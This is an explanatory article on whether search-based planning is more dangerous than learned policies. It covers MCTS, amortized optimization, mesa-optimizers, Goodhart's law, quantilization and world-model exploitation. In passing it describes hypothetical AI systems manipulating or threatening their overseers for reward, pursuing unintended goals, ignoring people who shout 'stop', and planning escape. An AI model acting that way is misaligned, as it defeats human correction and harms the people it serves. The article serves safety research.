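# Whether explicit search and planning is the most dangerous form of optimization in AI

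## What search, planning and learned policies are

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems choose what to do by search, which means they generate candidate actions, score each one and take the best. Chess engines are a familiar example. Others use a learned policy, a function trained to map a situation directly to an action without comparing alternatives. A neural network that steers a car from camera images is a typical learned policy.

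AI safety researchers, who work on preventing serious harm from AI systems, have long disagreed about whether systems that use explicit search are more dangerous than those that don't. They worry about a system that pursues an aim nobody intended, and does so well enough that people cannot easily stop it. Early theory in the field pictured a planner that goes through the possible courses of action and takes whichever scores highest. Critics of this picture reply that most modern systems are learned policies, which work differently and may be safer. Others answer that a learned policy can do the same harm without any search. Because the dispute depends on how these systems work, this section explains that first.

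### The parts of a planning agent

Planning is search over sequences of actions, and a planning agent has three parts. The world model predicts the results of actions. The objective scores outcomes or plans. The planner proposes plans and tries to find the one with the highest score.

A warehouse robot must bring a crate to a loading bay while a forklift is working in the middle aisle. The planner proposes three plans: drive straight down the aisle, go round by the wall, or wait for the forklift to leave and then take the aisle. The world model predicts 40 seconds and a collision for the direct route, 70 seconds for the wall and 55 seconds for waiting. If the objective subtracts one point per second and 1,000 points for a collision, the plans score −1,040, −70 and −55, so the robot waits. If the designer had forgotten the collision penalty, the robot would have driven into the forklift with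 the same predictions, because the direct route would have had the best score, −40. In a common refinement called model predictive control, the robot carries out only the first step of the best plan, observes the result and plans again.

Specialists call this decision-time planning. According to *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the term usually means that a reinforcement learning agent interacts with a world model to find out which actions will have good consequences in its current state. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts it with background planning, where the agent uses the model to improve itself while it is not interacting with the real environment. The Dreamer systems, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers at length, use background planning. Their world model generates imaginary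 experience, and a policy trains on it. DreamerV4 learned its world model from 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play without reward signals, and its developers added rewards only afterwards, to train the policy. So a system can have a good world model and still not search when it acts.

### From best-of-n to tree search

Best-of-n, the simplest search in common use, needs no world model. A language model generates n answers to the same prompt, a reward model gives each one a numerical score, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a Monte Carlo search (one that uses random sampling) and notes that it needs no extra training. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) treats the method as trading extra computing time during generation for higher expected reward.

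The gain from sampling more answers can be large. If each answer has a 10 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is right is 65 percent with ten answers and 96 percent with thirty. But the system must still select a right answer. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) argues that sampling more answers helps only when they differ enough from one another and the selector is reliable.

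Best-of-n is also wasteful, because nothing in the first twenty answers guides the twenty-first. Monte Carlo tree search does make use of what it has already found. Rémi Coulom introduced it in 2006 for the board game Go, where a position offers around 200 moves, against about 35 in chess, and where nobody had found an efficient formula for judging a position. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, sets out the method. The program builds a tree of positions that starts from the present one, and it repeats four steps, typically 1,000 to 10,000 times:

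- Select: go down the tree, choosing at each position the move with the highest selection value, until a position with an untried move turns up.
- Expand: add that move to the tree.
- Playout: play on from there to the end of the game, in the original version with random moves.
- Backpropagate: carry the result back up the path, adding one to the visit count of every position on it and, after a win, one to the win count.

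The selection value that most programs start from is the UCT rule:

$$\mathrm{UCT}(j) = \frac{w_j}{n_j} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_j}}$$

Here $w_j$ is the number of wins through move $j$, $n_j$ the number of visits to it, $n$ the number of visits to the position above it, and $C$ a constant that sets how much the search explores. The left term favors moves that have done well, and the right term favors moves that the search has hardly tried. In Plaat's small example, move a has one win from one visit and move b one loss from one visit. With $C = 1$ their values are 1.83 and 0.83, so the search tries a again. If every later playout through a also ended in a win, b's right term would keep growing while a's shrank, and the search would return to b on its eleventh pass.

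When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest win rate, because a high win rate may come from a few lucky games. The program has all the parts of a planning agent, with the rules of the game as its world model and winning as its objective.

### Policies, and two kinds of optimization

A learned policy does none of this when it acts. The network takes in the situation as numbers and, in a single pass through its layers (a forward pass), outputs an action or a probability for each possible action. A hard position takes no more computation than an easy one.

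Many policies come from reinforcement learning. The system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. The learning algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters to make actions that led to high reward more likely in similar situations. In the basic form, without a world model, the reward matters only during training, and the finished network doesn't have to look it up. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes the reward as a source of updates to the policy.

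Millidge took a pair of terms from statistics to name the contrast. Direct optimization computes a good answer to each new problem when the problem arises. For a problem $x$, with $f$ as the objective and $y$ ranging over the possible answers, it is

$$y^*(x) = \arg\max_{y} f(y; x)$$

where argmax means the option with the highest score. For the warehouse robot, $x$ is the situation, $y$ a plan, and $f$ the objective applied to what the world model predicts. Amortized optimization does the work beforehand. Given a set of problems $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with known solutions, training fits the parameters $\theta$ of a function $\hat{y}_\theta$ so that its outputs come close to those solutions:

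$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \hat{y}_\theta(x_i) - y^*(x_i) \rVert^2$$

Solving a new problem then takes one evaluation of $\hat{y}_\theta$. This is called amortization because the computation used in training is spread over every later use. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives an example from image modeling in which a trained network solved 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, with the same quality as solving them from scratch, which took 8 seconds. Training doesn't require known solutions, since it can instead adjust $\theta$ to make the network's outputs score well on $f$. Amos counts most reinforcement learning policies as amortized solutions to control problems.

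The two kinds lie on a continuum. Amos calls a network fully amortized if it never uses $f$ after training, and semi-amortized if it still uses $f$ while computing its answer. The difference is clear at the extremes. Millidge observes that a chess program built on search needs only the rules and a lot of computation, whereas a network that plays by amortization alone would have to train on millions of games. Millidge also bases a safety argument on this difference, since an amortized system's abilities depend on how far its training generalizes.

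The strongest game programs combine search with a learned policy. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from only their rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Monte Carlo tree search uses the probabilities to decide which moves to explore, and uses the estimate in place of random playouts. During training, the program played against itself, running 800 simulations per move. The learning algorithm then moved the network's estimates toward the actual results and its move probabilities toward the search's choices. The network thus became an amortized version of the search, approximating its choices with far less computation, and each improvement in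 the network made the next round of search better. In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, AlphaZero lost no games while examining 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

The Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how much search can add to a network's play. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports an Elo rating of 5,185 for the full program and 3,055 for the network alone, choosing moves without search. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four, so the network alone would have won practically no games against the full program. It was still a strong player, and *Clarifying mesa-optimization* cites its rating as a sign of how much a network can do in a forward pass.

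People also seem to mix the two. Millidge cites cognitive science research which finds that people respond quickly and out of habit on familiar tasks or under mental load, and plan deliberately on new and difficult ones.

### What counts as an optimizer

AlphaZero's programmers wrote its tree search by hand, but training might also produce a network that contains a search nobody wrote. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines this possibility. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Behavior alone therefore doesn't show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but its inventor did the searching for a good design. The training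 algorithm is an optimizer, since it searches over network parameters, and a trained model that is itself an optimizer is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word the paper uses as the opposite of "meta").

The term matters for safety because a mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one its designers trained it on. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent may learn the objective of reaching doors or of reaching red things, and its behavior in the training mazes would not reveal which.

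Matthew Barnett, in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, objected that the definition of a mesa-optimizer excludes cases it should include. Hubinger and colleagues offer humans as an example, because evolution selected for reproductive success but produced brains that pursue other things. But Barnett argued that people rarely weigh more than three or four options for any action, that their choices depend mostly on the habits that bring those options to mind, and that nobody has located an explicit objective in the brain. His other example is a small network that plays a game of chests and keys and has learned the rule "go to the nearest key". The rule is a good proxy for reward in training, but it can go wrong elsewhere even though the network does no search.

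Abram Demski made a related complaint in *Selection vs Control*. Demski uses "selection" for search, which tries many options and keeps the best. A controller has only one path through the world and has to steer along it, as a thermostat, a plant or a guided missile does. The 2019 definition covers only selection. A chess program is a controller with selection inside it, and Demski thinks systems begin to look like agents before they get that far.

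One of the paper's co-authors, replying to Barnett, gave up the claim that optimization is the right description of all such systems. The co-author still held that a trained system's goals can differ from the criterion that training selected for, which can happen without search. Another reply defended a weaker role for search by comparing three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape at every waking moment, Carol would leave only through an open door, and Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on escape for one. Bob resembles Carol in temperament, but a prison architect has to treat him like Alice. On this view, a system that searches for a small part of the time, toward a bad goal, is already worth worrying about.

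Hubinger defended the definition on other grounds on the podcast AXRP in 2021. Two models can behave identically in training and differently afterwards, Hubinger argued, so predicting which one training will produce requires a description of their internal workings. This is a good reason to have a mechanical definition, though such a definition works best where the mechanism is distinct. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares today's networks to a grandmaster with one second to move, who plays without calculating, using instincts developed over years of calculation. If this comparison is right, the capacity for search comes in degrees, and there may be no clear answer to whether a network is an optimizer.

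The definition helps specify what to look for inside a network. It is a poor definition of danger, because evidence should settle which systems are dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they assume that search is enough to produce a coherent objective but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

### Danger at equal capability, and danger through capability

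Search could be the more dangerous kind of optimization in two ways. A system that searches could be more dangerous than an equally capable learned policy. Search could also be dangerous because it makes systems more capable.

AlphaGo Zero shows how easily the effects of search can be confused with the effects of capability. The program is about 2,000 Elo points weaker without search. If playing Go well were dangerous, removing search would make the program safer, but so would using a smaller network or less training, so the comparison would not show whether search itself adds danger. A fair test would involve training a policy until it played as well without search as the program does with it, then comparing how the two behave when the objective is slightly wrong or the situation is unfamiliar.

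If search is more dangerous than other methods at equal capability, developers can make AI safer by getting the same abilities from systems that do not search. If search is dangerous only because it makes systems more capable, avoiding it helps only as long as it keeps a system weak, and a system that gains the same abilities another way will be just as dangerous.

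## Why choosing the highest-scoring plan is thought dangerous

The classical argument against search starts from an ideal planner with unlimited computing power. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defined such a planner and named it AIXI. It acts in a series of steps, and after each action it receives an observation and a numerical reward. If AIXI knew the probability $\mu(q)$ of every possible environment $q$, it would choose

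$$p^* = \arg\max_{p} \sum_{q} \mu(q)\, V^{pq}$$

where $V^{pq}$ is the total reward that policy $p$ would collect in environment $q$. A policy here is any rule for choosing actions from past experience, learned or not. AIXI doesn't know the probabilities, so it uses a mixture of all computable environments that gives simple ones more weight. No computer can calculate this mixture exactly, and Hutter offered AIXI as a mathematical definition of AI rather than a practical design.

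AIXI chooses the highest-scoring policy from all possible policies, including those nobody would want. Humans would use reward to teach the agent what is good and bad, but Hutter noted that a sufficiently intelligent agent might get more reward by manipulating or threatening its teachers. If such a policy yields more reward than honest work, AIXI chooses it. Hutter saw this as a problem with any intelligence superior to humans, not just AIXI.

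Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI safety, came to a similar worry by asking how people could state what they want. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) sorts genies into three kinds: those you can safely tell "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", those for which no wish is safe, and those that lack much power or intelligence. In a later note, Yudkowsky denied ever arguing that a superintelligent machine would struggle to understand human values. The essay's point is that those values are complex, which matters because people would have to get the machine to care about them.

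Any score that people write down for a planner is therefore likely to be a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the real aim once someone optimizes it hard. IBM, for example, once paid programmers by the line of code, which made the number of lines an even worse measure of productivity. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the explanatory site Arbital, sets out Yudkowsky's version of the law for AI. A plan can score high because it is good or because the proxy overrates it, so an agent that picks the highest score tends to pick overrated plans, even if it has no ill will.

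Arbital gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth \$10 each, and the agent's estimates of them are typically off by \$2. The other five are worth −\$20 each, and the estimates are typically off by \$100. None of the estimates is biased, but the agent will choose one of the bad actions about 90 percent of the time, because the highest of five very inaccurate estimates usually exceeds the highest of five accurate ones. An agent that knew how unreliable each estimate was could discount the uncertain ones. But Arbital points out that a wide search would then favor actions where the agent had misjudged how reliable its estimate was.

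Better engineering is unlikely to close the gap between the score and the aim completely. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the limits of models, data and training guarantee systematic deviations from the intended objective, however well developers specify it. The harm a gap does depends on its shape, as two simple cases show.

### When the winning plan disappoints but is still good

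Suppose every plan has a true value $V$ and the evaluator makes an error $Z$, so the score is $U = V + Z$. Let $V$ and $Z$ be independent, each with a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Their variances add, so $U$ has variance 2 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average. The best of 1,000 plans therefore scores about $1.41 \times 3.24 \approx 4.6$. Because $V$ and $Z$ have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any given score:

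$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{2}$$

The winning plan is thus worth about 2.3, which is less than its score and less than the 3.24 that an evaluator without errors would have achieved. But it is still better than about 99 percent of all plans, and a wider search improves it further. With 100,000 candidates, the best score averages 6.2 and the winning plan's true value averages 3.1.

A less accurate evaluator only lowers the fraction of the winning plan's score that reflects its true value. If the error has variance $\sigma^2$, that fraction is $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ on average, so an error with a standard deviation of 3 makes it one tenth. Arbital credits Scott Garrabrant with observing that the highest-scoring plan is still the best choice in this setting, and acknowledges that nobody had yet written out the exact conditions under which Goodhart's curse applies.

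### When the winning plan is a disaster

Now suppose that one plan in 10,000 fools the evaluator, scoring far above all the others while being disastrous. Argmax picks such a plan whenever the candidates include one. With $n$ candidates drawn at random, the chance of this is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{n}$$

The table below sets this chance beside the quality of the best ordinary plan.

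| Candidates | Average score of the best ordinary plan | Its average true value | Chance that argmax picks a disastrous plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 6.2 | 3.1 | over 99.99% |

If a disaster counts as −100, the expected result is about 1.0 with ten candidates and about −7.4 with 1,000. So a little search helps but a lot does great harm, even with the same evaluator. Testing might not reveal the danger. People who checked 1,000 random plans by hand would have a 90 percent chance of finding none that fools the evaluator, in which case they could reasonably conclude that it works.

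Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a proxy can fail. In regressional Goodhart, which occurs with normally distributed errors, selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional Goodhart unavoidable with any inexact measure.

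Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score leads to cases where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Plans that fool the evaluator are an example, because the score is a reasonable guide to the other plans. *Embedded Agency* notes that this kind of Goodhart failure is harder to anticipate, because a system's behavior changes sharply as it gets stronger, and that typical outputs avoid it.

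Causal Goodhart arises when an action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A teacher who alters students' grades raises the grades without teaching anything. Similarly, a planner that manipulates the people who reward it raises its reward without achieving the goal. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. The standard example comes from colonial India, where the authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left adversarial Goodhart out of its account because its models were too weak to actively manipulate a measure.

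### Why the tail of the error matters

With normal errors, hard selection keeps paying off, and with rare enormous errors it eventually ruins the result. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, explain the difference by the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how fast large errors become rare. An error $X$ is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

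$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

A distribution that is not heavy-tailed is light-tailed. The normal distribution is one example, since a value more than 5 standard deviations above the mean is less than 1 percent as likely as one more than 4 above it. In a heavy-tailed distribution, an error above 2,000 might be a quarter as likely as one above 1,000. Kwa and colleagues mention financial returns as a familiar heavy-tailed quantity.

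They model optimization as keeping only the plans that score above a threshold, and ask what happens to the average true value of those plans as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of the true value and its tail is light enough, the average true value grows without limit, provided that the values themselves have no upper limit. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, then

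$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

This means that extreme selection does no better than picking a plan at random. The name "catastrophic Goodhart" refers to this result.

The earlier essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives the intuition. When errors are light-tailed, a plan with a very high score is most likely fairly good with a fairly large error, because an extreme value of either is so rare. When errors are heavy-tailed, one huge error is more likely than two moderate contributions, so the highest scores come almost entirely from error. A little selection still helps, but the gain shrinks to nothing as selection gets stronger. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, a higher score among the top-scoring plans even goes with a lower true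 value.

Even so, errors that are independent of the true value cannot make the chosen plan worse than a random one on average. The example above ends in disaster because the errors depend on the true value, with the largest errors falling on terrible plans. A review published with *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* argues that people should expect such dependence. Smiles usually indicate happy people, but they would indicate nothing in a world that held far more inanimate copies of human faces than humans. Likewise, an expert's opinion of a proposal is usually a good guide to its quality, but not if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

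Kwa and colleagues accept that independence probably fails in practice, and their example shows that light-tailed errors are not enough without it. The evaluator makes errors only on middling plans, those with a true value between −1 and 1, and these errors are normally distributed with an average of zero. They are also twice as variable as the true values, so at high enough thresholds nearly all the plans that pass are middling ones the evaluator overrated, and harder selection stops improving the result.

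Kwa and colleagues also found that one reward model's scores for 16,000 answers written by the language model Llama 7B-chat were close to normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. Other researchers had nevertheless found that optimizing hard against reward models makes answers worse, and Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and quality explains this.

A proxy can also fail without random error, because it leaves out something that matters. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth discusses a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which resources are limited and the proxy counts only some of the things that matter. In this model, maximizing the proxy eventually drives everything it leaves out to the lowest possible level, because any resources still used for those things could raise the proxy instead.

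In Neth's example, the true value of a world is its happiness $x$ plus its beauty $y$, and the available resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.6. A planner that counts only happiness ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is worse than starting with 3 of each but slightly better than starting with 2 of each. Neth argues that maximizing a proxy does harm if the present world has some of a good that the proxy ignores, and if every possible world with the least amount of that good is worse than the present one. This condition seems easy to meet, but the result holds only in the long run and does not establish how soon the harm begins.

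### Choosing less hard

If the danger comes from taking the highest score, an obvious remedy is to accept a lower one. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a precise version called quantilization, by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, which might give each action the probability that a human would take it. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, say the top 1 percent.

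In the severe case, where one plan in 10,000 is disastrous, the top 1 percent contains all the disastrous plans. They make up one hundredth of that group, so the quantilizer has a 1 percent chance of disaster. That chance stays the same no matter how many plans the system considers, whereas for argmax it approaches 100 percent as the number of plans grows.

The general bound follows from the same reasoning. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of each action in the top fraction by $1/q$ and gives every other action a probability of zero. For any cost $c$ that is never negative, with $\gamma$ as the base distribution and $Q$ as the quantilizer's choice,

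$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \frac{1}{q} \sum_{a \,\in\, \text{top } q} \gamma(a)\, c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]$$

A quantilizer that uses the top 10 percent of actions causes at most 10 times as much hidden harm on average as acting from the base distribution, and one that uses the top 1 percent causes at most 100 times as much. The designers don't need to know what the harm is, as long as they believe it is small on average when actions come from the base distribution.

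Taylor also proved that no other method gives a better guarantee of this type, and the essay *when to use quantilization* explains why. If a method makes some action far more likely than the base distribution does, that action might be the one with the hidden cost. Subtracting a penalty for unusual actions and then taking the maximum doesn't solve this, because the agent still chooses one fixed action.

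Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, since it can make any answer at most $n$ times as likely as it would be in a single sample. In the severe case, best-of-100 also has a 1 percent chance of disaster. The ordinary answers it selects are worth 1.8 on average, compared with 1.9 for the top-1-percent quantilizer. Search with few candidates is therefore a soft form of optimization.

Developers of language models commonly use a different limit. During training, they subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the model close to its starting point. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when the reward has a heavy tail. A policy can behave normally almost all the time and very rarely produce an output with an enormous, mistaken reward. Its average reward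 can then be arbitrarily high while its penalty stays close to zero. Unlike a quantilizer, which limits how much likelier any single action can become, the KL penalty limits only the average departure.

Another remedy is to cap the reward, which makes its distribution light-tailed. But Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can misrepresent the goal when real outcomes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward has no incentive to avoid huge losses or seek huge gains.

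Quantilization performs worse than argmax whenever the highest score can be trusted. In the mild case, where errors are normally distributed, the top-1-percent quantilizer gets plans with an average value of 1.9, while argmax over 100,000 candidates gets 3.1. A smaller $q$ improves the plans but loosens the bound in proportion. With the top 0.1 percent, the average value of ordinary plans rises to 2.4, and the chance of disaster in the severe case rises to 10 percent.

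The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. If people cause a disaster once in a million actions, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 1 percent of those actions may cause one every 10,000. According to MIRI's announcement, ordinary quantilizers also do badly in repeated games, perhaps because the risk accumulates. A system with a 1 percent risk of disaster per decision has a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster over 100 independent decisions.

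On the other hand, a well-chosen base distribution can guard against some evasions. MIRI gives the example of a system that must reduce cancer and could do so by increasing some other fatal illness. If such plans are very unlikely under the base distribution, a quantilizer seldom picks one, however well it scores. The announcement responds similarly to the objection that an agent content with a good enough result might build a maximizer to do the work. A quantilizer will avoid this too if building a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution.

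Whether to quantilize depends on what can go wrong. According to *when to use quantilization*, maximizing can make sense if the hidden losses are limited. If hidden effects could be enormously good as well as enormously bad, only plain imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee. Rare great benefits may offset rare great harms in the base distribution, and selection could remove the benefits but keep the harms. According to the essay, Taylor's assumptions may fit some tasks, but this still needs experiments.

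### What the argument assumes

The argument against argmax assumes that the score stays fixed during the search, but people often revise a measure when they see it failing. Neth suggests that they optimize the best proxy they have, stop when things get worse, and try to build a better one. This requires them only to know whether things are getting better or worse. The method can work for public policy, where harm usually appears gradually, but it helps much less against a single plan that does irreversible damage.

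An agent might also treat the score as an uncertain estimate of what people want, and revise it on its own. Arbital replies that somebody must still define what is being estimated. In its example, the programmers define human values by reference to human brains. While the AI is still uncertain about what brains want, it listens when people object. Once it scans a brain and concludes that brains most want heroin, it no longer treats shouts of "stop" as evidence.

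The space of plans must also be wide enough to contain some that the evaluator gets badly wrong. A warehouse robot choosing between three routes is unlikely to have such a plan among its options. A chess program can search millions of positions without this problem because the rules define its final objective, winning, exactly. Planners that act in the real world search a wide space of plans with an imperfect score, and errors in their predictions can also make bad plans look good.

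The argument assumes strong selection for high scores, and explicit search is only one way to select strongly. Arbital applies the same reasoning to gradient ascent, which changes a system in small steps that raise its score and so moves it toward whatever the score overrates. A policy trained for a long time on a flawed score could therefore acquire disastrous behavior even if it never compares plans when it acts.

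## How planners exploit errors in a learned world model

Even a planner with a perfect objective can choose badly, because it scores plans by their predicted results. A chess program can predict results exactly from the rules, but a robot has to learn a world model from data, and that model is wrong in some situations. Model exploitation means choosing plans that look good only because of the model's errors. This is another case of Goodhart's law, with the predicted result as the proxy.

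*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) described planners exploiting model errors as a frequent problem and proposed keeping plans close to the world model's training data. Experiments from 2026 measure how often this happens and compare planners with learned policies.

### The cross-entropy method

Many of these experiments use the cross-entropy method, a way to search when the possible actions are too many to list, as with the movements of a robot arm. The planner first converts an image of the present situation and an image of the goal into lists of numbers called latent states. Then, as *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes, it repeats five steps:

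1. Sample: draw a few hundred action sequences at random from a normal distribution, centered on zero in the first round.
2. Predict: use the world model to work out where each sequence would lead.
3. Score: give each sequence a cost, which is lower the closer its predicted result comes to the goal.
4. Keep: select the sequences with the lowest costs, called the elites.
5. Refit: change the mean and spread of the distribution to match the elites, and sample again.

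After the last round, the planner returns the mean of the distribution as its plan. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) uses the squared distance between the predicted final state $\hat{z}_{H+1}$ and the goal state $z_g$ as the cost of a sequence $a$:

$$C(a) = \lVert \hat{z}_{H+1}(a) - z_g \rVert^2$$

Suppose a plan is a single number, the force of a push, and the world model predicts that a force of 2 reaches the goal. The first round samples 300 forces from a standard normal distribution. The 30 forces closest to 2 average about 1.7, so the second round samples around 1.7 with a much smaller spread. After a few rounds, nearly every sample is close to 2. If reaching the goal actually takes a force of 3, the search still settles on 2, and further rounds only bring the samples closer to 2.

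### Plans that work only in the model

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested what happens when such a search runs longer. The adversarial examples in their title are images optimized until a classifier confidently mislabels them. In the paper's example, a classifier labels a mosaic of colored blocks a tabby cat with probability 0.99. Tian and colleagues suspected that a planner could similarly find actions that a world model wrongly predicts will reach the goal.

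Tian and colleagues used world models that other researchers had released, and ran the cross-entropy method with 300 sequences per round, 30 elites and 30 rounds. A planner's user normally sees only the final plan, but they executed the plan from every round in a simulator, always starting from the same state, and compared the predicted cost with the true one.

In a task called Wall, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. Over 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 56 percent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 percent after 30 rounds and 28 percent after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout. After 30 rounds, the planner failed 52 percent of the problems it had solved in at least one round. On every problem where Tian and colleagues could compare a successful plan with the failing one that replaced it, the world model gave the failing plan the lower cost.

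The damage was smaller on two other tasks. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, the success rate fell from a peak of 0.68 to 0.64, and on TwoRoom, another navigation task, it fell from 0.80 to 0.77. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, some of them with a second planner, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which also samples and refits. In seven combinations, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 percent, and in two of those it failed on none. Exploitation is common with these planners but not universal.

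The Wall result also has a special cause, a mismatch in the released training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The world model learned from both and underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent's position, and the planner exploited this with actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and trained the model further, success rose from 0.39 to 0.82. The flawed model's error on held-out data had been normal, so a developer relying on that check would have missed the problem.

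### Why the model's own predictions do not reveal the failure

A natural defense is to detect bad plans before executing them. Tian and colleagues took problems that the planner had solved and tried to distinguish later plans that failed from those that still worked. On a scale where 0.5 is a random guess and 1 is perfect separation, the predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did no better than guessing, and the best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube.

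These scores fail because they use the same predictions that the planner has already optimized. The planner keeps a plan through thirty rounds of selection only if its predicted ending looks like the goal, whether or not the prediction is true. On Cube, 95 percent of the failing plans had predicted endings as close to the training data as a real image is, even when the plan would drop the cube in the wrong place.

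Selection also depends more on model error as the search narrows. Early candidates differ a lot in true cost, so the predicted costs mostly rank them correctly. On Wall, 85 percent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs at round 10. At round 20 only 44 percent did, so most of the predicted difference was model error.

Limiting the actions helps only a little. Some failing plans on Wall used actions larger than any in the training data, so Tian and colleagues clipped every action to the range of that data. This raised success on Wall but lowered it on Cube and TwoRoom. Only 3 percent of the actions on Cube had been out of range, and the planner kept failing by combining in-range actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the same risk and therefore adds a second measure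 of success to the cost instead of relying on the latent distance alone.

### The round-trip check

Unlike an image, a plan includes the actions that are supposed to cause the predicted result. Tian and colleagues use those actions to test whether a plan agrees with its own prediction. They trained a small network on real data to infer, from two consecutive states, which actions lead from one to the other. During planning, the network infers actions from the predicted states, and the planner penalizes the plan if its actions differ from the inferred ones.

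The world models in these tests predict only one state for every five actions, and two states cannot reveal all five. An agent that takes three steps right and one left ends up in the same place as one that takes two steps right. The network therefore infers only the sum of each block of five actions. With $\hat{c}(a)$ as the predicted cost of plan $a$, $H$ as the number of blocks, $s(a_t)$ as the sum of the planned actions in block $t$ and $g$ as the network, the planner minimizes

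$$\hat{c}(a) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{H} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \lVert g(\hat{z}_t, \hat{z}_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The table gives the success rates for a single search without replanning.

| Planner | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method, stopped at its best round | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Cross-entropy method, 30 rounds | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
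| The same with clipped actions | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| The same with the round-trip check | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The check only has to penalize bad plans more than good ones, by enough to outweigh the model's error in favor of the bad ones. It doesn't have to identify which individual plans are bad. It added at most 3.1 percent to the planning time and performed better than early stopping, using more candidates, or penalizing disagreement among five world models. Inferring every action separately scored only 0.64 on Wall, because it also penalized good plans for details that cannot be inferred from the states.

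The check suits tasks in which the effects of actions add up, and it did little on Reacher, where forces on a robot's joints have more complicated effects. It brought no significant gain to the six planners that rarely exploited their models, so Tian and colleagues advise against using it with those. To find out which planners need the check, developers must execute their plans and see which fail. That is easy in a simulator, but a robot that works among people cannot safely try out bad plans.

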